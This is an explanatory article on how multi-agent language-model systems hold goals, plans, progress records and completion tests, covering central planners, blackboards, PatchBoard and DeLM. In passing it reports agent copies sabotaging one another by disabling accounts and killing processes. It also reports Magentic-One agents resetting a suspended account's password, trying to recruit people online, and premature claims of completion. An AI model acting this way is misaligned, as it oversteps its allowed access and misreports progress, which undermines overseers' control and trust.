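# Who holds the goals of a system built from many AI agents

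## What does it mean for many AI agents to share a goal?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language-model programs that work together on one task, such as rewriting a large piece of software or proving a theorem. People give the system a goal at the start, and the agents then divide the work among themselves or have one agent assign it. The system needs a statement of what the people asked for, a plan, a record of what has happened so far and a way to tell when to stop. Designers have put these in quite different parts of the system, and the choice affects how well it works and whether anyone outside it can find out what it is pursuing and correct it.

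### Agents, harnesses and handoffs

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. On each pass, the model reads some text, chooses an action such as editing a file or running a program, and receives the result as more text. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes the steps in more detail. Software assembles the text for the model, and the model proposes a next step. The software then checks that step against its policies, carries it out, and adds the result to the stored state before the next pass begins. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, a stopping condition holds, or a fixed number of passes runs out.

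A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the history of a long job outgrows it. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model replaces the history with a summary when the window is nearly full. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but omits redundant tool output. The agent then resumes with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Agents can also save notes to files and read them later. An instruction from the first hour of a job therefore reaches the agent on the third day only if it is in the summary or the notes, or if software adds it back.

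That software is the harness, the ordinary program code around the models. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it by what it controls: the model's input, the tools the model may call, where state is stored, when checks run and when work may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four conditions that a program must meet to count as a harness, one of which is having control mechanisms such as limits and verification. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the harness's single purpose as giving the model, at every step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. Under any of these definitions, the harness has a part in the goal because it determines whether the model's input includes the text of the goal when the model acts.

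Many systems have a planner, an agent that holds a goal, divides it into tasks and assigns them to workers, the agents that carry them out. (Engineers also call the planner an orchestrator or lead agent, and a worker a subagent.) The message that passes a task or a result from one agent to another is a handoff, and it is usually much shorter than the work behind it. According to Anthropic, a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that critical details are often missing after several such handoffs. A constraint on how the work may be done is the kind of detail that can be lost.

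These systems grew much larger during 2026. In January, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) described hundreds of agents at the software company Cursor that spent close to a week building a web browser. By November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) had reported that a team of 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

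### When agents share a goal and when they do not

Agents that run the same model in the same workplace can still have different goals. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers instructed three copies of one model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, and did not tell any copy about the other two. Copies of every model tested soon took the others' work for deliberate interference and began to sabotage it, disabling accounts and running scripts that found and stopped rival processes. Some runs ended in a truce, including 98% of those with Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models at the time. The agents had to negotiate these truces because their instructions did not specify whose target language should win.

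The same study includes the opposite arrangement, in which 45 agents received an identical prompt, to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and could coordinate on a forum. Each agent could read the whole goal. Cursor's workers are somewhere in between. Lin writes that they do not concern themselves with the big picture and simply finish the task they have picked up. It would be odd to deny that those workers share a goal with the planners, although a worker may never see it stated.

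A workable definition that covers both cases is that agents share a goal when their tasks all derive from one statement of what is wanted, and a person or mechanism can appeal to that statement to settle conflicts between tasks. The three translators met neither condition. The definition doesn't specify how much of the statement each agent can see, and this accounts for much of the difference between designs.

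### Five things that "the goal" can mean

Suppose an online pharmacy's product pages take 4 seconds to load. The pharmacy asks a planner and several workers to cut this to 2 seconds, within a fixed budget and without removing the allergy warning. The warning checks each medicine against the allergies on the customer's file. This lookup is one of the slower parts of the page, so removing the warning would be an easy way to save time.

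An engineer on this project who was asked where the goal is could reasonably point to any of five things. One is the goal statement, the text that sets out what the system should achieve and what it must not do on the way. Here it contains a target (2 seconds) and two constraints, the budget and the warning. The plan is to compress the images, store copies of common pages, and load the customer reviews last. It is separate from the goal statement, because the planner can discard the whole plan without changing the goal statement. Alenezi makes the same distinction using the belief-desire-intention model, an older theory of artificial agents in which desires correspond to goals and constraints, intentions to the plans an agent has adopted, and beliefs to its memory and its picture of the world.

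The progress record is the stored account of what the agents have done, what failed and what remains. For the pharmacy, it might note that compressing images cut the time to 3.1 seconds and that a trick with delayed loading broke the page on older phones. Without that note, a worker that starts fresh next week may try the same trick. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program over nearly 2,000 separate sessions, so they needed such records to carry knowledge of the project from one session to the next.

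The system also has a completion test, which checks whether it has reached the goal. The pharmacy's test could be a script that loads a hundred pages and averages the load times. Unless someone adds a check for the allergy warning, a site without the warning will pass, and more easily than a site with it. The goal statement and the completion test can therefore conflict even when the statement is well written and the script runs correctly.

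The fifth item is the authority to change any of the other four. The pharmacy's manager may decide that 2.5 seconds is good enough, or raise the budget. The planner may reorder the tasks. A worker that discovers how long the allergy lookup takes should report it but is not entitled to rewrite the constraint. This authority is easy to overlook because it need not be recorded in a file. The idea of goal drift depends on it, because a system's objective has drifted when it changes without a decision by anyone who has that authority.

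### Possible holders

The holder of one of these things is the person, program or store whose version counts when versions differ. The holder of the completion test is whoever or whatever decides whether it has been passed.

People can hold the goal, often through an issue tracker, the task board where software teams list their work. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony, a system that works this way at OpenAI. Symphony gives each open ticket its own agent, restarts the agent if it crashes, and stops it if a change in the ticket's status means the work is no longer wanted. The harness can also hold the goal. Symphony's harness keeps the single authoritative list of which tickets are running or waiting for another attempt, and it reads its standing instructions from a file that the team stores alongside its code.

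A goal can also be stored in the context window of one agent, typically the planner, or of every agent, as with the 45 that searched for security flaws. It can be stored in a shared record that all agents read and write. Finally, it can be part of the models' trained dispositions, the habits and standards that a model brings to any task. Anthropic gives the example of a person who tells an agent to buy new shoes without stating the size and price constraints. If the agent respects those constraints, it does so because of its training.

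Real systems usually spread the five things over several holders. In the Fermat project, no single component contained "the goal" in all five senses. Researchers fixed the goal statement in advance as a list of 60 propositions ending in the theorem itself. They named one agent as lead, told it to divide the work, and told the other 999 to expect tasks from it and to ask it if a task was unclear. The agents used a shared database of instructions, tasks and notes to claim work and log what they had finished. A grader checked the proofs they submitted, and the harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each with encouragement to keep going.

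Symphony divides authority differently and less neatly. Agents usually update the tickets themselves, and a successful run may end with a ticket marked for human review instead of done, so a person makes the final judgment. But agents can also file new tickets when they notice something worth improving. According to Kotliarskyi and colleagues, people evaluate and schedule these tickets, and agents later pick up many of them. The agents therefore supply some of the system's future goals, subject to human approval.

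### The written goal and the model's own representation of it

Unlike the other holders, trained dispositions cannot be opened and read. They also raise a problem for the other holders, because a sentence in a model's context window does not determine what the model represents internally or what it will pursue.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this gap by having GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move step by step across a grid to a goal square. They compared each move with the best one available. The moves got worse as the grids grew larger and had more walls, but mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity and used them to recover a rough map of its own position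 and the goal's, as the model represented them. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of that match will be chance, since there are only four directions, but it suggests something the moves alone could not show, that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid and not from the pursuit of a different goal.

Another of their tests gave contrary evidence. The researchers put a key on the grid with no door for it to open. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt was competing with an association from training, where keys usually mean progress in a game. They could not show that the representations they decoded cause the behaviour, because altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when they altered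 every layer at once.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates from subtasks what a model can do, then measures how far it uses those abilities on the full task. A model can fall short of a written goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has, and only the second counts against its goal-directedness. In the pharmacy, putting the allergy constraint into a worker's context ensures that the text is there, but someone still has to test whether the worker acts on it.

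### Three designs for the pharmacy

Researchers often sort multi-agent systems by who communicates with whom. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes centralised systems, in which one agent directs all the others, from hierarchical ones with several levels of control, decentralised ones in which agents negotiate directly, and systems with a shared pool of messages. In terms of who holds the goal, a hierarchy repeats the centralised pattern at each level, which leaves three basic designs. The table shows where the pharmacy's goal would typically be held in each.

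| | Central planner | Shared record | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal statement | In the planner's context; workers see their own tasks | In a document that every agent can read | In full in every agent's context |
| Plan | In the planner's context | In a common task list from which workers claim items | In each agent's context, adjusted through messages |
| Progress record | In the reports that workers send to the planner | In entries that all agents write to the store | In each agent's own notes |
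| Completion test | The planner compares the load time with the target | A script or a designated agent checks the state of the store | Each agent judges its own pages, and some rule combines the verdicts |
| Authority to make changes | The manager for the statement, the planner for the plan | Whoever has permission to write to that part of the store | The manager for the statement, each agent for its own plan |

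None of these entries is required. A pharmacy with a central planner could still let the harness run the timing script, and Anthropic notes that working systems often combine designs. In Google's commercial *Swarm (/swarm)*, for example, agents coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work.

The designs differ most visibly when the goal changes during a run. Suppose the manager decides on the third day that the dosage table must stay on the page as well. With a central planner, the manager tells one agent, which then has to work out which active workers need to know. With a shared record, the manager edits one document, and the new constraint takes effect for each agent when it next reads that document. In the distributed design, the change has to reach every copy of the goal, and until it does, some agents are still working towards the old goal.

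## What happens when one planner holds the goal?

In the central design, one agent keeps the whole goal and gives every other agent a piece of it. Microsoft Research published a full account of such a system in 2024, showing what the planner does at each step. The system's models are long out of date, but Microsoft still offers the same procedure to developers.

### Two loops and two ledgers

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name with one planner and four workers. One worker operates a web browser, another reads files, a third writes programs and the fourth runs them. The planner, called the Orchestrator, receives the user's request and works through two nested loops.

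The outer loop produces the task ledger, a document that contains facts, guesses and a plan. The planner first lists facts that are given or verified, facts to look up, facts to work out by calculation or reasoning, and educated guesses. On the pharmacy job, the load time of 4 seconds would be a given fact, the size of the product images would be something to look up, and the idea that the images cause most of the delay would be a guess. Labelling guesses lets the planner use information from its model's training without treating it as established. The planner then reads a description of each worker and writes a plan in ordinary language that assigns each step to a worker. Neither the planner nor the workers have to follow the plan exactly.

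The inner loop runs once for each action. The planner reads the task ledger and the conversation so far, and answers five questions:

1. Has the team fully satisfied the request?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction or question should that agent receive?

The answers make up the progress ledger. If the request is not yet satisfied, the chosen worker carries out its instruction and reports back, and the planner answers the questions again. Whenever the planner finds that the team is repeating itself or not making progress, it adds one to a stall counter. In the experiments, the team could continue until the counter went above 2, which gave it some room to recover from small errors.

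After that, the planner returns to the outer loop. It considers what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, updates the facts and guesses, and writes a new plan. All agents then clear their contexts, so the workers start again with no memory of the failed attempt. They can use its lessons only if the planner put them in the ledger or repeats them in an instruction. The run ends when the planner judges the task complete or when the run reaches a limit on time or attempts. The planner then reviews the full transcript and gives an answer, or its best guess.

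The planner therefore holds the goal statement, the plan, the progress record and the completion test, since its answer to the first question decides whether the work is done. None of the five questions is about constraints. During development, a configuration error kept the agents from logging in to a test website, and they tried so often that the site suspended the account. They then tried to reset its password. In a few other runs, agents tried to recruit people to help by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors and, once, drafting a freedom of information request. All of these actions could count as progress under the third question. They failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because the researchers stopped them.

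### What the planner contributed

Magentic-One's scores were close to the best of October 2024 on two of the three tests. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, it correctly answered 38% of the questions in GAIA, a test that requires web searches, file reading and calculation. GPT-4 alone had scored about 7%, and people 92%. Magentic-One scored 27.7% on AssistantBench, a test of time-consuming web look-ups. On the third test, WebArena, which uses imitation websites, it used only GPT-4o and completed 32.8% of the tasks, far behind the leading system's 57.1%.

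To measure how much the planner contributed, Fourney and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one that only chose which agent would speak next. Performance on GAIA's public questions fell by 31%. For comparison, removing the worker that reads files lowered performance by 39%. The replacement planner kept no ledgers, made no plan, did not check for loops and gave the workers no explicit instructions, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a written record from that of the other functions.

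The researchers also had GPT-4o label the problems in the logs. The most common was agents repeating an unproductive action, such as the same failed web search, even though the stall counter is meant to catch this. The second most common was the system marking tasks as complete without enough checking. A planner that both directs and judges the work has no second opinion unless it asks a worker for one.

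The planning may have cost several dollars and taken tens of minutes per task. Magentic-One compared better with competing systems on hard tasks than on easy ones. Fourney and colleagues suspect that the overhead is worthwhile when a task needs many steps but adds chances for error when a task needs only a few.

### Saving the plan outside the planner

Magentic-One's planner kept its plan in its prompt. The lead agent in Anthropic's Research feature also saves its plan to external memory before it creates any workers, according to the company's June 2025 article *How we built our multi-agent research system*. The system cuts off any context that grows beyond 200,000 tokens, and without the saved copy it could lose the plan.

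The workers then search the web in parallel, each with its own context, and send back their findings. The lead combines these and decides whether to change its strategy or create more workers. When it has enough information, it passes the documents and the report to a separate agent, which finds a source for each claim.

This arrangement, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead divided this task among workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

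It is less clear that central planning caused the improvement. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the benefit may have come from using several contexts to read more text, which other designs can also do. At the time, Anthropic advised against multi-agent systems for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and it put most programming in this group. That advice was soon outdated, as large teams of agents were programming together by 2026.

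Later models have left less room for improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives BrowseComp scores of 83.7% for a single agent and 86.6% for a multi-agent system. R&D World (2026), which compiled figures from Anthropic's reports, shows scores rising from 84.3% with a single agent to 88.5% with a multi-agent system for Opus 4.8, and from 88.0% to 93.3% for Mythos 5. The Mythos 5 team still gave over 40% fewer wrong answers than the single agent. These gains are not comparable with the 90.2%, which came from a different test.

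### What limited memory does to the goal

Saving a plan protects it, but the planner still has to read what its workers send back. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *STACKPLANNER* that most central systems add each worker's results to the planner's memory, whether or not they are useful. The memory fills with repetition, and an early mistake stays there and influences every later decision. The planner may then stray from its plan, divide the work badly or repeat earlier exploration.

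Their system, StackPlanner, makes tidying the memory one of the planner's actions, alongside planning, delegating and finishing. The memory is a stack, a list in which new entries go on top. When a stage of the work is complete or the record has become wordy, the planner can replace a run of entries with a summary. When a line of work proves mistaken, the planner can delete those entries and keep a short note of why that work failed. Zhang and colleagues trained the planner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for correct final answers and also for its memory operations. StackPlanner also has a second memory, which holds experience from earlier tasks, including reusable procedures.

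They tested it on questions that require several steps of research, using small open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so all the scores are low. They measured F1, the overlap between a system's answer and the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100. With the larger model, StackPlanner scored 38.3 on a test called 2WikiMultiHopQA, against 29.7 for OWL, another centralised system, and 36.5 for the best single agent. Removing each memory in turn gives a better idea of what it contributed. The results with the smaller model were:

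| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | GAIA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 32.92 | 16.48 | 7.71 | 16.23 |
| Without task memory | 29.90 | 10.76 | 4.68 | 13.53 |
| Without experience memory | 28.47 | 8.99 | 5.53 | 7.69 |
| Without either | 17.12 | 7.43 | 2.47 | 6.33 |

Managing the task memory helped on all four tests, though the 3-point gain on GAIA is only about four of its 127 questions. On the other three tests, the planner's scores fell more without its experience of earlier tasks than without a managed record of the current task.

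The goal in each of these tests is a question that fits in a sentence or two. The results show that a tidier memory helps a planner find answers, but they don't show that it would keep a long list of constraints intact. In the formal description of StackPlanner, the current goal is separate from the stack, which should protect it. A person's feedback during the run goes onto the stack. The planner treats this feedback as a high-priority constraint, but the description doesn't exempt it from being summarized later.

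Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) reports that constraints do get lost in this way. It lists problems that grow worse the longer Claude plans and carries out a complex task in one context window. Claude may stop early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review, and it tends to favour its own findings when it has to check them. It also loses details of the original objective, especially after compaction, and summaries can drop details such as prohibitions.

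### Moving the plan into code

Fourney and colleagues had suggested a stricter kind of central control, in which the planner writes its plan as a program for the computer to execute. Claude Code gained such a feature, called dynamic workflows, in May 2026. Claude writes a script for the task, which then starts the workers, repeats steps and chooses between branches. Anthropic's documentation describes this as a difference in who holds the plan. Without a workflow, Claude chooses the next assignment turn by turn, and every result enters a context window. A workflow script keeps the intermediate results in its variables, so only the final answer reaches Claude's context. Engineers used workflows to convert Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another.

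According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, the plan stays on track however big the task becomes, because the coordination happens outside the conversation. This is plausible for the order of the steps, since compaction cannot alter a script. But the model also wrote the instructions that the script passes to the workers. If it left out the allergy warning, the script will repeat the omission for every page of the site.

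A person can at least look for the omission before a run begins, because Claude Code normally shows the planned phases and offers the script for reading and editing, although some settings skip this step. Changing the plan later is more awkward, because a relaunch reuses saved results only up to the first worker whose instructions have changed, then reruns that worker and all those after it.

The documentation also says that in one mode, Claude Code uses a classifier to review what the agents do, and an instruction from a script to a worker does not count as a request from the user. Otherwise a planner could write instructions that gave its workers permission for something the user never asked for.

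Microsoft has kept the planner in charge during the run. *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a stable version of the Magentic-One procedure in which developers supply their own workers. The planner still checks a progress ledger each round and makes a new plan when the team stalls. Developers set the limits, which in Microsoft's example are ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. The planner decides everything else between the goal and the answer. According to Microsoft's documentation, the procedure's performance outside the original Magentic-One design is untested.

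### One place to correct, one place to go wrong

A single planner keeps one current version of the plan, so anyone who wants to change it knows where to go. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits central control with coherence across the whole task and clear accountability. Microsoft's version can pause after the planner writes its plan so that a person can approve it or send it back with comments. StackPlanner offers some evidence that later corrections work too. Zhang and colleagues gave it 100 requests to revise a report it had already written. It changed only the affected parts and scored 71.1 out of 100, compared with 59.6 for an agent that rewrote the whole report and 56.2 for one that started afresh. The requests were short and local, and they did not test what happens when a user's goals change repeatedly.

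A planner's mistakes spread to its workers as easily as its corrections do. WebArena includes a forum called Postmill that is filled with Reddit content, and its tasks call the forum Reddit. In some Magentic-One runs, agents noticed that Postmill was not the real Reddit and directed the team to the real site, until a network block stopped them. Fourney and colleagues responded by adding an explanation of the website to the prompt. This took only one edit, but someone had to notice the misunderstanding first, and no worker had its own copy of the goal to check the planner's reading against.

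The planner can also slow the work down. In Magentic-One it chooses one worker at a time, so the other three sit idle. Anthropic's lead agent runs its workers in parallel, but it has to read all their findings before it can decide what to do next. Cursor's planners can start further planners for parts of a project, which spreads the reading among more agents but also divides the goal again.

What worries me less than speed would worry a pharmacist.

 

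A slow planner delays the pharmacy, but a planner that knows the work only through summaries could leave it without an effective allergy warning. Fourney and colleagues compare their planner to someone giving technical support by phone, who knows what to do but must rely on the caller to do it and describe the result. Their browsing agent can read a long document and answer the planner's question about it, which saves many exchanges but leaves the planner with only the answer. Suppose a worker reports that the product page now loads in 1.9 seconds but doesn't mention that the allergy warning appears only after the customer has paid. The planner would see that the target had been met and have no reason to look further.

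People who supervise the planner are often in the same position. He and colleagues observe that most systems show users a final answer or, at best, a simple list of steps, and hide the intermediate states. Their prototype displays the plan as a graph, with the inputs, outputs and logs of each subtask, and lets a user select one part and ask the planner to revise it. The planner then receives only that part and its connections to the rest, because the full plan and conversation can distract it and lead to badly formed output. The rest of the plan stays unchanged, but the planner would not see a constraint written only there while making the revision.

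## What happens when the goal and the progress sit in a shared record?

A shared record lets every agent read what the others have found without going through a planner. On the pharmacy project, one worker could write down that the allergy warning now appears only after payment, and any other agent could read that entry and object. Researchers built such systems in the 1970s. They called the shared record a blackboard because the design imitates experts standing around a board, each adding what they know. They soon found that a blackboard open to every agent still needs some way to choose which agent acts next.

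### Hearsay-II and its scheduler

*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a program from Carnegie Mellon University that answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, and one of its test questions was "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Any short stretch of sound fits many words, so the program had to keep several possible interpretations until other evidence decided between them.

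Its blackboard had levels for short segments of sound at the bottom, then syllables, words, word sequences and whole phrases above them. Each entry was a hypothesis, for example that a particular word occupied a particular stretch of the recording, with a credibility rating. Separate programs called knowledge sources wrote these hypotheses. Each had a condition, which described when it could contribute, and an action. One knowledge source turned segments into syllables. New syllables met the condition of another, which looked up the words that contained them. Some worked in the opposite direction, predicting which words could come next in a phrase and checking them against the sound. No knowledge source called another directly, because each responded only to changes on the board.

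This produced far more possible actions than the computer could carry out. Hearsay-II therefore had a scheduler, which estimated how much each waiting action would help recognise the sentence, ran the one with the highest priority, and then recalculated. When Erman and colleagues compared it with a version that ran every available action in no particular order, the scheduler cut the error rate from 48% to 29% and the processing time by more than half.

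The board held the progress record, but most of the goal was in other parts of the system. The scheduler's priorities encoded the aim of finding the most credible reading of the whole sentence. The completion test was a knowledge source named STOP, which ended the work when a complete sentence had a high enough rating or the program had used up its resources.

The scheduler's choices were only as good as the ratings it relied on. On average, a correct word hypothesis ranked between fourth and fifth against about 20 incorrect competitors. Acting immediately on such uncertain entries did harm, so the developers made the lower levels run in a fixed order and let the scheduler choose freely only at the level of word sequences and above.

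Hearsay-II also performed worse than HARPY, another, simpler Carnegie Mellon system that compiled every permitted sentence into one network of 15,000 nodes and searched it for the best match. HARPY got the meaning of 5% of the test sentences wrong, compared with 9% in Hearsay-II's better result, and used about a third of the computation. Erman and colleagues accepted that a blackboard's flexibility may be unnecessary once there is a good method for a particular problem. If speeding up a pharmacy's pages always took the same four steps, a fixed script would probably work better than a blackboard too.

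### A second board for the plan

Hearsay-II's scheduler contained its policy for deciding what to work on next. BB1, which Barbara Hayes-Roth developed at Stanford, kept its policy on a separate blackboard. *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) describes a domain blackboard that holds partial solutions to the problem and a control blackboard that holds a changing plan for solving it. The plan consists of broad strategies and narrower decisions about which kinds of action to favour. Control knowledge sources write and revise the plan just as other knowledge sources write solutions.

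BB1 repeats three steps. It carries out the chosen action, which may change either board. It then adds any newly triggered actions to its list and rates the whole list against the current plan. Finally, it picks the highest-rated action that is ready to run.

Johnson and Hayes-Roth follow this cycle in PROTEAN, a program that works out the three-dimensional shape of a protein by fitting its parts together. On cycle 27, the action with the highest rating, 196, was to fit two helices to each other. It could not run because one helix had no position yet relative to the part used as an anchor, so BB1 ran an action rated 92 instead. The blocked action triggered a control knowledge source, which wrote a temporary goal on the control board to favour any action that would position that helix. Such an action ran on cycle 30. BB1 then withdrew the temporary goal and returned to the blocked action on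 cycle 34.

A person inspecting BB1 could therefore read what the system was currently trying to do and what it had found. A scheduler still compared the ratings and made the choice, but it now followed a written plan that the system could change as it worked. Johnson and Hayes-Roth showed that this was possible but did not measure whether it improved PROTEAN's solutions.

### Language models around the board

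Older systems needed a specially written program for each kind of knowledge. Language models removed that need, but something still had to choose which agents acted. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) gives that job to another language model. In its system, LbMAS, this control unit reads the question and the board, then selects the agents for the next round. Each selected agent receives the contents of the board as its prompt and adds its own message. The agents keep no memory of their own, so anything missing from the board is lost to them.

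Some agents are experts that the system creates for the question at hand. Others have fixed roles. A planner breaks the question down, a critic points out errors, and a conflict-resolver sends agents that contradict each other to a private part of the board to discuss their disagreement. A cleaner deletes messages it considers useless or redundant, and a decider ends the work when it judges that the board contains enough for an answer. If the decider has not ended the work after four rounds, all the agents propose answers and the system picks the one most similar to the rest.

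LbMAS averaged 81.7% on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The next best multi-agent system scored 80.6%, and a single model, Qwen 2.5, scored 80.1% when told to reason step by step. On the MATH test, the single model scored 76.4% and LbMAS scored 72.8%, partly because LbMAS assigned each agent at random to Qwen or to Llama 3.1, which was weaker at mathematics. With Qwen alone, LbMAS scored 78.6% on that test. These models are now old. The questions were also short enough for one model to handle alone, so a shared record had little chance to help.

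The cleaner would matter more on a long job. It saves tokens by keeping the board short, but any entry it removes is gone for every agent. If it mistakenly removed a note about the allergy warning as a repetition, agents without their own memory could not restore it.

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a board for a narrower purpose, to find the right files in a large and loosely organised collection. Each helper studies one group of files in advance, and another helper searches the web. A planner that assigned this work would have to know which helper understands which files. In this system, the main agent posts a request without addressing it to anyone, and the helpers decide whether they can answer. In one example, three of eight helpers volunteered, and their replies covered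 all the files the question required.

Salemi and colleagues tested the value of volunteering by building a version in which the main agent assigned tasks to the same helpers by name. Volunteering raised the average score across three sets of data science questions from 24.0% to 28.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 27.6% to 31.4% with Claude Opus 4. Compared with the best alternative for each model, volunteering improved scores by 13% to 57% in relative terms. The 57% gain came from a small open model whose score rose from 5.0% to 7.9%.

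The advantage tended to be greater for larger collections, where a planner needs more information about its workers. On astronomy questions that drew on 1,556 files, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.5% with assigned helpers and 18.0% with volunteers. But the volunteers cost 1.8 times as much per question, and some of the improvement may have come from consulting more helpers.

In Salemi and colleagues' system, the main agent keeps the question, makes the plan and decides when to stop. Helpers write their replies to a separate board that only the main agent can read. This keeps them from influencing one another, but it also prevents them from correcting one another's mistakes. In terms of who holds the goal, the system is closer to a central planner with an open call for help than to Hearsay-II.

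### Checking every edit

A shared record is also exposed to the mistakes of everyone who writes to it. PatchBoard (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) stores the state of the task as structured data and lets agents change it only through edits that an ordinary program has checked.

An agent called the Architect runs once, at the start. It turns the user's request into a blueprint that contains the layout of the record, the roles of the workers, the fields each role may read or change, and rules for which changes should start which worker. An Architect might let one worker add claims and another mark them as verified, for example, and give neither access to the other's fields. From then on, a program called the kernel is in charge. It shows each worker a limited part of the record, and the worker replies with a proposed edit. The kernel accepts the edit only if all of these conditions hold:

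1. The edit has the correct format and uses only permitted operations.
2. The worker's role has permission to change every field the edit touches.
3. The edit works on a temporary copy of the record.
4. The changed copy still fits the layout in the blueprint.
5. The change obeys any further rules that the blueprint sets.

The kernel logs every accepted edit with the worker that made it and a fingerprint of what that worker had read. It also logs rejected edits and the reason for each, but never applies them to the shared record. An accepted edit may then start another worker under the blueprint's rules. Rules fixed in advance therefore determine which worker acts next, instead of a scheduler's estimates or a language model's judgement.

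Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean apple on the dining table. It completed 84.6% of 630 runs, compared with 61.6% for Flock, another blackboard system, and 30.8% for a system built with LangGraph, in which a supervisor directed three workers. PatchBoard also beat a plain blackboard and one with structured data but without PatchBoard's checks and permissions. Limiting how much of the record each worker saw was one of the most useful features, and the smallest limit tested, 1,000 characters, gave the best results.

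They also introduced 200 faults of each kind on purpose and counted how many got into the record:

| Fault | Plain blackboard | Structured blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly formed edit | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type of data | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Edit the worker had no right to make | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim in the correct form | 70% | 66% | 43% |

Enforcing a set format kept out most malformed edits but only about half of the unauthorised ones. Stopping the rest took explicit permissions. Neither measure could stop a false claim entered in the right field. For example, a pharmacy worker with permission to report on the allergy warning could write that it works when it doesn't, and the kernel would accept the entry unless another check tested the page. On questions that needed evidence from several documents, PatchBoard was about as accurate as the other systems,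 and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims.

PatchBoard makes authority over the goal explicit, since a designer can stop every worker from editing the constraints. Its weak point is the Architect, which interprets the request only once, before the work begins. The kernel checks whether the blueprint is well formed but cannot check whether it includes everything the user asked for. ALFWorld has clearly defined goals, but Zhang, Shi and colleagues expect open-ended work such as software engineering to need richer layouts and more complex checks.

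### DeLM: a shared record without a planner

The newest of these systems, DeLM (Decentralized Language Models), works without a scheduler, a control unit or an Architect. Mao, Gu and colleagues at Stanford designed it to reduce the time agents spend waiting for each other or repeating each other's work. They first posted their paper, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, in June 2026 and later revised it. DeLM runs two or four copies of an existing programming agent, either OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Each copy has its own workspace and produces its own complete solution. The agents coordinate through a log of findings and a queue of tasks.

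Agents can add to the log but cannot change or delete its entries. A FACT entry records a finding that observations support, and a FAIL entry records an approach or idea that the evidence contradicted. Both include their evidence and the conditions under which they apply. A third kind of entry summarises a finished task. On the pharmacy project, a FAIL entry might record that storing whole pages for reuse hides the allergy warning from logged-in customers, and include the steps to reproduce the fault.

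Entries are short, but agents can attach files to them. Other agents can inspect an attached file or copy it into their own workspaces, and the software does not overwrite local changes it cannot account for. An agent reading the log normally sees only the entries added since its last visit. If it finds a fault in another agent's work, it adds a FAIL entry, and the correction is added as a further entry. The log keeps every entry, unlike the shared record in LbMAS, where a cleaner can remove them, but agents can still inherit an error from an entry they trust.

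Agents divide the work through the queue. The first agent to start reserves part of the work for itself and posts other parts for its peers. After that, any agent can add tasks or claim open ones. The first claim on a task wins, and an agent can hold only one unfinished claim at a time. (Cursor had earlier tried and failed to coordinate agents through a shared file.) Every agent can see who has claimed each task and whether that agent is still running. If an agent stops before finishing, another that needs the result can build it instead of waiting. Who acts next in DeLM therefore depends on the agents' own choices and on a rule in the harness that prevents two of them from claiming the same task.

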